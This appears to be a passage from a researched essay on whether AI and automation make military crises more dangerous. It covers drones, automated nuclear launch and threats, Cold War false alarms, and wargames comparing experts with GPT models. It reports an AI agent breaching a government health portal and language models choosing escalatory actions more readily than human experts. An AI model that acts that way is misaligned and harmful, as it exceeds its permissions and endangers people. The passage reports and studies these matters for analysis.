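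The governments most tempted by automation may also be the least willing to accept such a check, because a leader who automates out of distrust for his officers is unlikely to want software that can refuse him. According to Hiebert, the Georgetown researchers suggest that China is automating partly because its political leaders distrust their officers, and Xi's anti-corruption campaign has purged more than half of the top ones.

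Torges starts from a slightly too generous view of existing armed forces. Soldiers have carried out many illegal orders, and in some nuclear-armed states one leader can already order a launch. Automation also need not concentrate control. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* suggests that Western forces may be well placed to benefit from AI because of their tradition of mission command, in which a commander states the aim and subordinates decide how to achieve it. The danger Torges describes comes from replacing officers, whereas software that showed a junior officer information once available only to headquarters would give her better grounds for questioning an order.

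Containment also creates a risk in a crisis. If A divides its drones among 30 separate control centres, no single break-in can compromise the whole fleet, but a ceasefire order must reach all 30. A centre that missed the order would keep fighting, and B might conclude that A had broken its word. Temporary authority would reduce this risk. If every centre needed a new order each hour to continue, any centre that missed the ceasefire order would stop within an hour.

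## How an adversary reads automated actions and threats

If drones run from one of A's control centres kept firing after a ceasefire, B would see the same explosions whether the centre's commander had defied the order to stop, the order had never arrived or the software had failed to carry it out. With little evidence, B's leaders would have to decide which of these had happened, and their response would depend on what they decided.

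B faces the same problem with the first shot in the strait, because it must judge whether A's leaders ordered the drone to attack the frigate. If B thinks they did, it will ask what they plan to do next, and hitting back may look like the only way to stop them. If B thinks the drone malfunctioned, A can settle the matter by apologising, paying compensation and repairing the software.

A's navy may also have delegated the decision to fire to the drone, which then acted within its settings. Nobody in A's capital chose this frigate as a target, but A's drones will fire again whenever the same conditions arise. Compensation would not prevent that, so B should ask A to change the settings. A's government could truthfully say that it had not ordered the shot, but B might feel deceived when it learned what the drone's orders had been.

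Mazarr and colleagues expect governments in a crisis to lean toward treating accidents as attacks, which may start a war that nobody ordered. Treating a real attack as an accident is also risky, because it may invite another attack.

### When nobody dies

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The two incidents differed in other ways too, so to get a cleaner comparison, Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, had 28 people with military experience play the same crisis in seven teams (*Wargame of Drones*, 2022).

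Each team acted as an American planning staff and had 30 minutes to recommend a response after a fictional state, Katunia, shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over a US ally's territory. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone, and the other three that it was a crewed MC-12 and all four people aboard had died. Lin-Greenberg assigned players at random and kept everything else the same.

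None of the four drone teams recommended a military strike, while all three other teams did. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one drone team agreed. The drone teams preferred steps such as diplomatic protests, moving flights back from the border or sending fighters to escort the next drone. Most still worried about looking weak after the loss, and one threatened force if Katunia did it again.

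Seven games is a small sample, but the result was as lopsided as it could be. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams would have recommended a strike either way, random assignment would put all three in the crewed group only one time in 35. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American military officers, who chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft even when the pilot had been rescued, so deaths do not explain the whole difference.

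All the players were American, and they made military recommendations without voters or politicians to answer to. Nobody played Katunia, so the teams never faced a counter-move. The experiment also covers only how people respond to losing a drone, and they are likely to respond much less calmly to being attacked by one.

In the best-known real case, Iran shot down a US Navy Global Hawk, a surveillance drone worth about $130 million, on 20 June 2019. American forces were preparing to strike back when President Trump called off the strike. He said a general had told him it might kill about 150 people, which he thought was out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned drone. "We had nobody in the drone," he said, and a crew would have made a big difference. The United States launched a cyberattack instead.

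The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) credits the absence of a crew with keeping the incident from becoming a wider war. Trump's own explanation supports this, but a strike came close enough to happening that it would be unwise to rely on the same outcome next time. Leaders have also held back after losing people. When North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969 and killed all 31 men aboard, President Nixon sent a large naval force to the area but did not attack.

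### Cheap losses and more incidents

Lin-Greenberg also makes the main counter-argument, that a state may shoot down its rival's drones more readily if it expects no retaliation, which he found in a further wargame. Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, an account of a talk he gave, describes the problem as moral hazard, in which people take more risks because they face fewer of the consequences. His 2025 book of the same name concludes that drones make conflicts more frequent but less likely to escalate. Whether the total danger falls depends on the size of each effect, as the earlier example of patrols in the strait showed.

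Frequent small incidents also make the next one harder to interpret. MIT Security Studies Program's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* quotes Lin-Greenberg's view that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder". The extra rungs help only if both sides agree on where they are. Suppose B shoots down three of A's drones in a month and A does nothing. B concludes that shooting down drones is safe. But A started with only five drones that could watch the strait, and losing a fourth would leave it nearly blind, so when B fires at another, A bombs the launcher. B could not have known how many losses A would tolerate, and A's earlier restraint had misled it. Lin-Greenberg expects repeated losses to bring stronger responses, and sooner from states with small fleets.

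### Not knowing the rival's software

A government may behave differently if it does not know how far its rival relies on machines. CSIS tested this in its 2023 crisis games. The 29 experienced players ran Green State, a nuclear power whose ally, Orange State, had a territorial dispute with another nuclear power, Purple State. Two groups of players received briefings that differed only in one intelligence estimate. One group knew how extensively Purple used AI, and the other knew only that it did.

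Purple's moves followed a script that the players did not know about. In the first round there was a crisis but no fighting. In the second, Purple's missiles hit Orange's bases and killed four of Green's military advisers. In the third, Purple attacked Green's own satellites, warning radars, airfields and ports with conventional weapons and threatened to use nuclear weapons.

CSIS found no statistically significant difference between players who knew about Purple's AI and players who did not in their overall approach to the first round, the parts of Purple's military network they chose to attack, or how likely they thought nuclear escalation was. In the third round, the two groups differed significantly. Players who knew about the AI chose limited strikes and talked about leaving Purple an off-ramp, while those who did not know attacked more forcefully, though without nuclear weapons. The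 second group said they did this to make up for what they could not find out.

That fits the pessimists' worry about opaque systems, but the evidence is weak. With about 14 players in each group, the test would usually miss a moderate difference. CSIS also made about six comparisons, so even if none of the differences were real, there would be roughly a one in four chance that at least one would look statistically significant.

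CSIS treats the lack of differences between its two groups as a reason to doubt that AI is inherently escalatory. Its games could not test this, because both groups faced a rival that used AI and differed only in what they knew about that AI. CSIS acknowledges that future games should include a rival without AI.

The players' discussions may be more useful than the statistics. Some worried that Purple's warning software could not distinguish a show of resolve from preparations for an attack, so sending more surveillance aircraft might trigger a warning. Others feared that an attack on Purple's communications would leave its software working from old information and giving worse advice. In the third round, players said they were signalling to Purple's algorithms as well as to its leaders.

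The CSIS researchers offer some reassurance on the first worry. They argue that because wars are rare and surveillance flights are common, software trained on past data should treat extra flights as routine. This argument is reasonable if designers let the software take into account how rare wars are. But designers who fear missing an attack may tune a warning system to treat extra flights as a threat.

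According to *Algorithms and Influence*, American national security experts in survey experiments were less likely to take military action when AI had analysed the intelligence than when people had. Israeli personnel showed the same reluctance towards targeting software. Lin-Greenberg's summary in the Cato Institute's *Perceptions of AI and Crisis Decision Making* adds that a rival's use of AI also affected the experts' decisions.

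### Machines that answer for dead leaders

So far the opacity of machines has been a problem that governments would like to avoid, but some strategists see a use for a machine that visibly takes a decision out of human hands. The main precedent is Perimeter, the Soviet system that Westerners often call Dead Hand, which could pass on launch authority if the country's leaders were dead.

Most accounts agree on how Perimeter worked, though experts dispute the details and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. Once someone switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found one, it checked for a working link to the leadership. If there was none, it gave launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker. A person still had to decide, but that person would have been junior, isolated with a few colleagues,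 and convinced that the country was under nuclear attack.

A system that ensures retaliation even if a country's leaders are killed discourages a strike on them. It may also calm them, because leaders who know that retaliation will follow their deaths can wait to see whether a doubtful warning is real. Moscow kept its own such system, Perimeter, secret during the Cold War, so it could reassure Soviet leaders but could not deter Americans who did not know it existed.

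In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in War on the Rocks that the United States might need its own version, "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". They worried that hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles could arrive before a president had ordered a response, and that a rival who believed this might be tempted to strike. They have since repeated the proposal, which remains very unpopular among specialists, including most of those who are optimistic about AI in other nuclear roles.

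The proposal to automate nuclear launch is weaker for the United States than for a country with a few vulnerable missiles. American submarines would survive a surprise attack, so the problem is getting an authentic order to them. More secure communications or a clear line of succession would help with that without giving a machine the decision. A system that acted on a warning would also lack Perimeter's most important safeguard, the requirement that a nuclear weapon has already exploded. Even that safeguard could weaken in a conventional war, because if bombing had cut the link to the leadership, a single nuclear explosion, perhaps an accident with one of the country's own weapons, would meet the remaining condition.

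### Throwing away the steering wheel

Perimeter was meant to guarantee retaliation, but *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) warns that a state could also automate nuclear threats to keep others from helping a neighbour it attacks. Such a threat is normally hard to believe, because carrying it out would bring nuclear retaliation. Automation could make it believable by removing the state's ability to back down. Thomas Schelling compared such contests to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws away the steering wheel, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash.

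Suppose B would gain 5 from crossing A's red line and lose 100 in a nuclear strike. If B thinks there is a 4 per cent chance that A's leader would launch, its expected loss is 4, so it crosses the line. If A hands the decision to a machine, and B raises its estimate to 30 per cent because the machine would not be deterred by the launch being suicidal, the expected loss is 30 and B does not cross.

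In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested the idea on British citizens and members of parliament. In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Respondents first read an ambiguous warning from Vladimir Putin against using missiles or strike aircraft to defend Estonia, and then an explicit threat to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO used them. In one version of the explicit threat, Putin kept control of the launch, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically.

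The first study, in September 2023, had 800 citizens as participants. Those who read about the automated threat put the chance of Russian nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher, and the chance of Russia launching by mistake about 13 points higher, than those who read the version with Putin in control. Twenty per cent of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed crossing the red line, compared with 11 per cent of the other group.

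That wording stated outright that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. A second study of about 1,060 citizens in February 2024 dropped it. Participants still found the automated threat more believable, but the difference in their willingness to cross the line was no longer statistically significant.

The third study used the milder wording with 117 members of parliament in October 2024. Each member read both versions in random order. The table gives their average answers.

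| | Ambiguous warning | Explicit threat, Putin decides | Explicit threat, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing the line (7-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of accidental nuclear use | not asked | 26.3% | 28.2% |

The politicians did not find the automated threat more believable than the one under Putin's control, but it made them about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line, a difference equivalent to ten or eleven of the 117 members. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members may have been less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, or may have thought an unprecedented system would give them a better excuse to offer voters for backing down. The study did not test either explanation.

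Schwartz and Horowitz's essay for War on the Rocks describes automated threats as more credible and better at making respondents back down. That fairly summarizes the first study but overstates the results for members of parliament, the respondents closest to the people who would decide. Stating the threat explicitly had a more consistent effect than automating it. Automated threats could still matter if only a minority of governments were tempted to use them. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend such systems, and they published the research in 2026 as *Delegating Destruction* partly so that others could prepare.

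### Bluff and malfunction

The experiment removed a large difficulty for the threatening state by telling respondents that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed the order and, in the automated version, that the system was on. In a real crisis, B could see a steering wheel fly out of a car window but could not see whether A's software had a hidden override. B also knows that a sensible leader would want an override.

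If B thought there was an even chance that A was bluffing, the 12 points that automation added in the first study would shrink to about six. A could make its threat more convincing by actually removing the override, but then A's leaders could not stop the launch if they changed their minds or the sensors made a mistake. If B also removed its override, neither side could stop its launch.

Malfunction weakens the threat in another way. B has a reason to obey only if obeying makes it safer. Let *q* be the chance of a launch if B crosses the line, *m* the chance of a launch even if B complies, *D* the damage to B and *G* what B gains by crossing. B should comply only when

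(*q* − *m*) × *D* > *G*.

In the example above, *D* was 100 and *G* was 5, so a machine with a *q* of 30 per cent easily kept B out. If the same machine had a 27 per cent chance of launching by mistake, complying would reduce the risk by only 3 points, and B might as well cross the line. An unreliable machine may frighten B, but it is a poor tool of coercion because complying does little to make B safer.

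By the politicians' average estimates, complying would have cut the chance of a Russian launch by about 11 points when the system was automated and about 12 when Putin decided. The one-point difference could easily be chance, but automation did not make complying look safer. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that fear of accidents could still help the threatening state, because brinkmanship works by raising the other side's sense of danger. That would be right if backing down ended the danger, for example because the threatening state had promised to switch the machine off afterwards and the other side believed it.

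The machine in the scenario would also be prone to error, because it would have to launch at the first sign of missiles or strike aircraft. Patriot's software mistook two friendly aircraft for missiles within two weeks in 2003. If a launch system had a 1 in 1,000 chance of making such a mistake each day, it would have about a 6 per cent chance of firing during a 60-day crisis even if NATO did nothing.

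### Proving an accident

Suppose B thinks an incident involving A's drone is equally likely to have been an accident or a deliberate attack, and A then says the drone malfunctioned. If A would claim a malfunction after 95 per cent of accidents and 80 per cent of deliberate attacks, the claim raises B's estimate of the probability of an accident only from 50 to 54 per cent.

To convince B that the incident was an accident, A needs to do something that a real attacker would avoid. It could ground every drone with the same software and let B examine the recordings. If A would do this after 80 per cent of accidents but only 10 per cent of attacks, B's estimate of the probability of an accident would rise from 50 to 89 per cent. Grounding the drones is persuasive because an attacker would need them the next day. But A will hesitate to ground them if it fears that B is about to attack, because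 it would need them too.

The Chinese balloon incident of February 2023 shows how little an explanation achieves when the other side cannot check it. China said the balloon was a civilian airship that the wind had blown off course over the United States. The United States called it a spy balloon, postponed its secretary of state's visit to Beijing and shot the balloon down. China's defence minister then declined a call from his American counterpart. American officials later acknowledged that the wind may well have carried the balloon off its planned route. The two countries had phone lines but no agreed way to verify such claims.

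The 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on incidents at sea required their ships to keep clear of each other's formations, use agreed signals, and not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side. It also required notice of dangerous exercises. Officers from both navies met every year to review recent incidents, which let them raise a captain's bad behaviour without involving national leaders.

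Horowitz's proposed agreement on autonomous incidents would apply the model to military systems that use machine learning. He suggests building on existing talks between the United States and China about incidents at sea. An agreement could, for example, require a state to report a malfunction within an hour, keep the recordings and withdraw similar drones from the area for a day. If states had agreed to these steps beforehand, taking them would look less like weakness, and refusing would be evidence that the incident was deliberate.

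The 1972 rules governed captains, who could be told to stay a mile away and could see whether the other captain had done so. Rules for software would be harder to agree on, because the recordings that prove a malfunction may also reveal how the drone recognises its targets. States may prefer to hand over only the drone's path and the times of its commands, which would show whether anyone had ordered the shot but not why the software fired. An agreement also needs people willing to admit mistakes, and the models in Payne's games never admitted any.

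### The American and Chinese channel

The United States and China have begun to build something similar, though not for drones. Their first attempt went badly. American officials went to Switzerland in 2024 to discuss runaway AI and found that the Chinese delegation wanted to talk about export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). The two governments tried again in May 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both with its ability to break into computer systems.

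On 25 September 2026, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a channel for "SI incidents", using the initials of super intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. China's State Council confirmed the agreement the next day in nearly the same words but wrote "AI", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng* pointed out that neither government explained what counted as an incident, how the channel would work or which agency would run it.

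Specialists quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the channel to deal mainly with accidents in cyberspace. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Australia, a US ally, has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. If an agent from an American company did the same to a Chinese ministry, Beijing would see an intrusion from the United States and would have to guess whether Washington was behind it.

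Triolo also said that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, because it cannot warn the other about incidents it doesn't know of. The two governments would then need a threshold for telling each other about an incident. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

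On 12 November 2026, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported that the two governments were still developing a channel for serious incidents involving each country's superintelligence models. They also planned to share good practice in testing such models. A naval drone that fired on a frigate by mistake would probably fall outside the channel's scope. Unless the two governments widen that scope, their navies would need a separate agreement of the kind Horowitz proposes, with officers on both sides who already know whom to call.

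## How well people manage crises without AI

Any claim that AI makes crises safer or more dangerous compares them with crises that people manage without AI, though warning officers have used computers for decades. The evidence on how well people do comes from real alarms and from games in which they play leaders, and there is less of it than the confidence of the debate suggests. In real alarms, people have stopped false alarms of nuclear attack because they knew whom to call.

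### Four false alarms

In the early hours of 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attack, showed a large Soviet strike because a training scenario was running on the live warning computers. Fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president on board. Officers checked with the satellite and radar stations, whose data showed no missiles, and called off the alarm, reportedly after six to eight minutes.

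On 3 June 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, showed incoming missiles in numbers that kept changing. Bomber crews started their engines. Duty officers called NORAD, whose sensors had detected no missiles, and the alarm ended within minutes. NORAD constantly tested its lines by sending messages formatted as attack warnings, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A failed chip was turning some of the zeros into twos. Engineers found the chip only after the fault recurred three days later.

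On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. The system had registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket flames. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, could not wait for the ground radars, which could detect a missile only once it rose above their horizon. He reasoned that a real attack would not begin with only five missiles, and he did not much trust the new system. After about five minutes he reported a malfunction, and the radars later detected no missiles.

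On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a research rocket launched from the Norwegian coast to study the northern lights. It was on a path that a missile from an American submarine might have taken. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crew. The alert reached President Boris Yeltsin, who reportedly opened the briefcase from which he could authorise a strike. Officers tracked the rocket and concluded after about eight minutes that it was not heading for Russia. Some specialists on Russian forces doubt that Yeltsin came close to ordering one.

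Petrov's decision is the standard argument for keeping a person in the loop, and it is a good one. But officers resolved the other three alarms without unusual judgement. In 1979 and 1980 they checked a source the fault had not affected, and in 1995 they watched the rocket until its path showed it was not a threat. If AI software merged every sensor into a single assessment, it could remove the independent source even with an officer still at the desk, because she would have no separate station to call.

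NORAD also dealt with many little-known alarms. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) gathers the public figures. A sign of attack from one sensor led to a first conference call. If a second kind of sensor also showed signs of an attack, a more serious call followed, and only a third call would have brought in the president. From 1977 to 1983 NORAD held between 43 and 255 first calls a year, 999 in all. Six alarms led to a second call and none to a third.

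That is an impressive record, but it comes from peacetime, and NORAD's standard of proof was lower in a crisis. Barrett and colleagues quote the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair, who wrote that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence (the general assessment of whether an attack is likely). Agreement between any two was enough for high confidence. In a tense week, intelligence would already have pointed to an attack, so one faulty sensor could have produced that confidence. NORAD was also prepared to treat an unexplained sensor failure during a nuclear crisis as a sign of attack, in case saboteurs had caused it. These rules, which people set without AI, made false alarms more convincing in a crisis, when they were most dangerous.

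### Skill or luck

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the American political scientist Scott Sagan asked whether the American armed forces had avoided nuclear accidents through good organisation or luck. He compared two competing theories. According to high reliability theory, an organisation can run hazardous technology safely if its leaders put safety first, build in back-ups, train people constantly and learn from mistakes. According to normal accidents theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed after the reactor accident at Three Mile Island, some systems are so complex and tightly connected that small faults will eventually combine in ways nobody foresaw. Back-ups may even add to the danger by making the system more complex.

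Sagan's archival research favoured the second theory. On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, which was probably a bear. The sabotage alarm, itself a safeguard, spread to other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the klaxon ordering nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to stop them on the runway.

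Three days later, radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. A test tape simulating such a launch had been running just as a satellite came over the horizon. In 1979, 17 years later, a simulated attack was again mistaken for a real one, so it seems NORAD had not learned from the earlier error.

After the alarms of 1979 and 1980, NORAD moved its testing to a separate facility and changed the messages it used to check its lines. Defenders of high reliability theory can fairly count this as learning. But organisations learn only from mistakes that people report, and reporting them can have bad consequences for the person who does it. By his own account, Petrov was reprimanded for failing to fill in his logbook during the alarm.

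### Why a clean record misleads

No false alarm has led to nuclear war, but that is weaker evidence of a low risk than it sounds. Barrett and colleagues considered the 37 years from 1975 to 2012, during which they assume warning arrangements stayed broadly the same. If the chance of an inadvertent war were *p* a year, the chance of getting through all 37 years without one would be (1 − *p*)³⁷. That is about 5 per cent if the yearly risk is 8 per cent, so the absence of war is good evidence only against yearly risks above roughly 8 per cent. If the risk were 2 per cent a year, the chance of 37 years without war would be nearly half.

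Much of what went wrong remains secret. NORAD has not released its false-alarm rates since the mid-1980s, so the lack of famous American false alarms after 1980 may only mean that later ones were not made public. The public did not learn about Petrov until the 1990s. Much less is known about China, India, Pakistan and North Korea. Some other kinds of American errors did become public later. In 2007 an American bomber crew unintentionally flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles across the country, and in 2010 controllers lost contact with 50 nuclear missiles for 45 minutes.

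The third difficulty is that if one of these alarms had led to a full nuclear exchange, there might be nobody left to study how officers handle alarms. So anyone who studies the Cold War will find that every alarm ended without one, whether the officers were very reliable or very lucky. Near misses are more informative than the absence of war, because historians could have found many of them or few.

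### An estimate for one kind of war

Barrett and colleagues tried to use this history to estimate the yearly chance of inadvertent war between the United States and Russia, meaning a war in which one state launches because it wrongly believes it is already under attack. This is narrower than inadvertent escalation. In a later RAND paper, *False Alarms, True Dangers*, Barrett also counts wars that begin when a state mistakes an event for a provocation.

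The 2013 estimate is based on a fault tree, a diagram engineers use for nuclear power plants. The tree starts with the disaster and works back through the combinations of events that could cause it. For a false alarm to cause a war, several things have to happen together.

1. **An alarm occurs.** Barrett and colleagues used the American rates from 1977 to 1983 for both countries.
2. **The alarm looks serious.** Outside a crisis, two kinds of sensor have to agree. In a crisis, one unresolved warning may be enough. They put the chance of a new crisis at between 0 and 6 per cent a year, most likely 2 per cent, which is one Cuban missile crisis every 50 years.
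3. **Nobody resolves it in time.** A leader may have up to half an hour if the missiles seem to come from another continent, and effectively none if they seem to come from a submarine nearby.
4. **The leader launches.**

A computer then drew 10,000 sets of values from the plausible ranges and calculated the yearly risk for each. The average was 2 per cent and the median 0.9 per cent. Ninety per cent of the results fell between 0.02 and 7 per cent. Assuming leaders would never believe an alarm outside a crisis, the average falls to 1 per cent and the median to 0.3 per cent.

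The range is wide enough to support almost any opinion. Over 50 years, a yearly risk of 0.02 per cent amounts to a 1 per cent chance of war, while the median amounts to 36 per cent and the top of the range to 97 per cent.

The fourth step is the weakest. No leader has launched on a false alarm, so the rate can't be measured. Barrett and colleagues used a statistical rule that starts by treating every probability as equally likely and then adjusts for the cases observed. After *n* refusals and no launches, the average estimate is 1/(*n* + 2). They know of only one alarm, in 1995, in which a leader explicitly considered an immediate nuclear response. That leader did not launch, so *n* is 1 and the rule gives a one in three chance that the next leader would. This seems much too high for a calm year and mostly reflects the lack of data. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that this is the most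 obvious weakness of their method, and they ask readers to trust the ranges and trends more than any single figure.

If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, and each believed the other was doing so, the median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent a year, because leaders would have longer to check a warning. Horowitz hopes that faster software will give leaders that extra time. An agreement on submarines could provide some of it without new software, though compliance would be difficult to verify.

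### People who play at nuclear war

When history has too few cases to study, simulated crises can show how people make decisions. Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button*, studied the declassified records of Cold War wargames in which senior American officials took part. The players held back from nuclear attacks partly because they feared retaliation, but also because they worried about their reputations or thought conventional weapons would work better. These were choices in a game, but they suggest that some reasons for restraint would remain even if the enemy could not strike back.

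Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) describe a more recent series of games with human players in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*. They ran the same game with 580 people in 115 teams, in places including the Naval War College, Stanford, Norway, Thailand and Argentina. Each team played the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state disputing a region with an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up a revolt and claimed the region. In the second, it invaded and was considering a nuclear first strike.

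No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and 9 per cent did in the second. Although 85 per cent of teams ordered air attacks in the second scenario and 81 per cent put their nuclear forces on alert, most wrote that they wanted to return to the situation before the crisis. Groups sometimes restrained individuals, and one player reported being "overruled and impeached as head of executive" for urging a nuclear strike.

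The researchers randomly decided which teams could hack the enemy's nuclear command network and which had a weakness in their own. Of the teams that could hack and had no weakness, 21 per cent used nuclear weapons, compared with 11 per cent of those that could hack but had a weakness. No team that was unable to hack used them. Confidence in being able to hack the enemy led to more nuclear use than fear of being hacked. Players who knew that their own network was vulnerable mostly became more cautious, which goes against the idea that fear of losing one's weapons leads to a first strike.

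Some teams responded to vulnerability in less visible ways, by giving junior commanders authority to launch or by automating retaliation. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons if the enemy successfully attacked the command network. These teams had no AI adviser and some chose automation on their own, so the human-only baseline already includes some of the arrangements that critics of AI fear.

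The 9 per cent is not directly comparable with the results of Payne's games, in which language models used nuclear weapons at least 81 per cent of the time. Schneider's teams wrote one plan for each scenario, while Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. A player with an independent 9 per cent chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn would use one at least once in 78 per cent of 16-turn games. Real teams' choices would not be independent, since a team that holds back once will probably hold back again, but some of the gap between people and models could still come from the length of the games.

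Results also depend on how researchers ask the question. *Evidence of the unthinkable* (Reddie and Goldblum, 2023) tested whether tailored nuclear weapons, whose effects are adapted to particular uses, make escalation more likely. Participants either answered a survey or played SIGNAL, an online game in which three players each run a country's military, diplomatic and economic affairs. The weapons appeared to make escalation more likely in the survey, but across more than 400 games the effect was smaller and not statistically significant. Because people may behave differently in a game than their survey answers suggest, a model's answers to a questionnaire such as the CSIS benchmark are a poor comparison for how people play.

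### Experts and language models in the same crisis

Comparisons between human and computer players in wargames are older than language models. Emery (2021), in *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, describes the wargames that RAND ran with human players in the 1950s, when many of its strategists had fled or lived through the Second World War. When the American military later replaced some players with computer models, play became more "rational" and nuclear use more common. Researchers have attributed this to the computers' lack of moral values and empathy.

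The best modern comparison is *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024). The latest version covers 214 national security experts in 48 teams and three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Older accounts of the study give smaller numbers because the 2024 conference version covers 107 experts in 21 teams and only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

The teams played senior officials who advise the American president. The game is set in 2026 near the Taiwan Strait, where Chinese militia boats are harassing an American aircraft carrier and its escorts. The militia fires light weapons at a helicopter without hurting anyone. The American commander asks to use a new AI defence system that can choose targets and fire by itself or leave the firing to a person. The president's priorities, in order, are to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalating the crisis.

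In the first move, teams chose any of seven orders, from holding fire at all costs to firing at nearby Chinese vessels. The researchers randomly varied how well the crew had trained with the system and how often it judged threats correctly, either 70 to 85 per cent or 95 to 99 per cent of the time. In the second move, the president had turned on the system regardless of the team's advice, and it had killed Chinese fishermen in the militia. Some teams learned that China was now claiming control of the sea and air around Taiwan, and others that it was calling for calm and had pulled its boats back. All teams then chose any of 14 responses, such as diplomacy, sanctions, cyber operations or an attack.

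Each model simulated a whole team. Given descriptions of six players, it wrote out their discussion and picked their orders. The researchers ran 80 of these games for each set-up. People and models never played against each other.

The experts and the models both changed their choices when China's behaviour changed. For 16 of the 21 possible actions, the researchers found no statistically significant difference in how often the experts and GPT-3.5 chose them. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. In the 2024 conference version, the figures were 13 for GPT-3.5 and 8 for GPT-4. The later version had twice as many experts, which should have made real differences easier to detect, but it found fewer, so some of the original differences were probably due to chance.

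A model can often match experts and still disagree with them on an important decision. GPT-3.5 matched the experts most often, but it was 23 percentage points more likely than either of the other models to order fire on Chinese vessels.

In the first move, all three models chose "hold fire unless fired upon" more often than the experts did, which is the more cautious choice. But GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely than the experts to let the AI system pick targets while a person fired. In the second move, all three models were more likely than the experts to increase weapons production. GPT-3.5 also tended to call up civilians, GPT-4 to gather intelligence at home and GPT-4o to launch secret operations. These choices show no common tendency towards war.

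The models' reaction to the president's priorities is more worrying. Adding them to the briefing made GPT-3.5 17 percentage points more likely to fire on Chinese vessels and 14 points more likely to let the system fire by itself, even though one of the priorities was to avoid escalation. GPT-4 became 24 points less likely to choose "hold fire unless fired upon". The models may have given most weight to the first priority, protecting American lives. The human teams always had the priorities, so nobody knows whether experts would have reacted the same way.

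Lamparth and colleagues also checked how often a team that had started cautiously became aggressive after the shooting.

| Players | Aggressive second move after an aggressive first | Aggressive second move after a cautious first |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 94% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 98% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 86% |

A cautious start did more to keep people calm than it did for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o. This suggests that experts who begin with restraint are better at keeping to it than the models are, which would matter in a real crisis. However, the margins of error overlap, and the definition of "aggressive" is oddly broad. In the second move it covers 12 of the 14 options, including gathering foreign intelligence and preserving the status quo. Only diplomacy and economic incentives count as calming. The paper describes this classification as subjective and meant only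 for comparing players with each other.

Unlike officials in a real meeting, the ones the models simulated made short statements and almost always agreed, even when the researchers told the model that the officials had to argue. Describing all the players as "strict pacifists" or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to their choices. In Schneider's games, by contrast, the group sometimes stopped a player who wanted to use nuclear weapons, which cannot happen in a simulated team whose members never disagree.

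The experts did not detectably change their orders when the weapon's accuracy fell from at least 95 per cent to as little as 70 per cent. With 48 teams, the test could have missed a moderate effect, and the smaller version had found a weak sign of one. But if the result is right, experienced people may pay too little attention to accuracy, which should matter most when they decide whether to turn on an autonomous weapon.

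The study measures how closely models resemble experts, not how well they manage a crisis. The scenario has no best answer, and the second move was the same whatever the team did in the first. A model that differed from the experts could therefore have been better or worse than they were. The models are also several generations old, so their preferences in these games are weak evidence about current models. The method is still useful because it gives people and machines the same briefing and choices.

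### What a usable baseline still lacks

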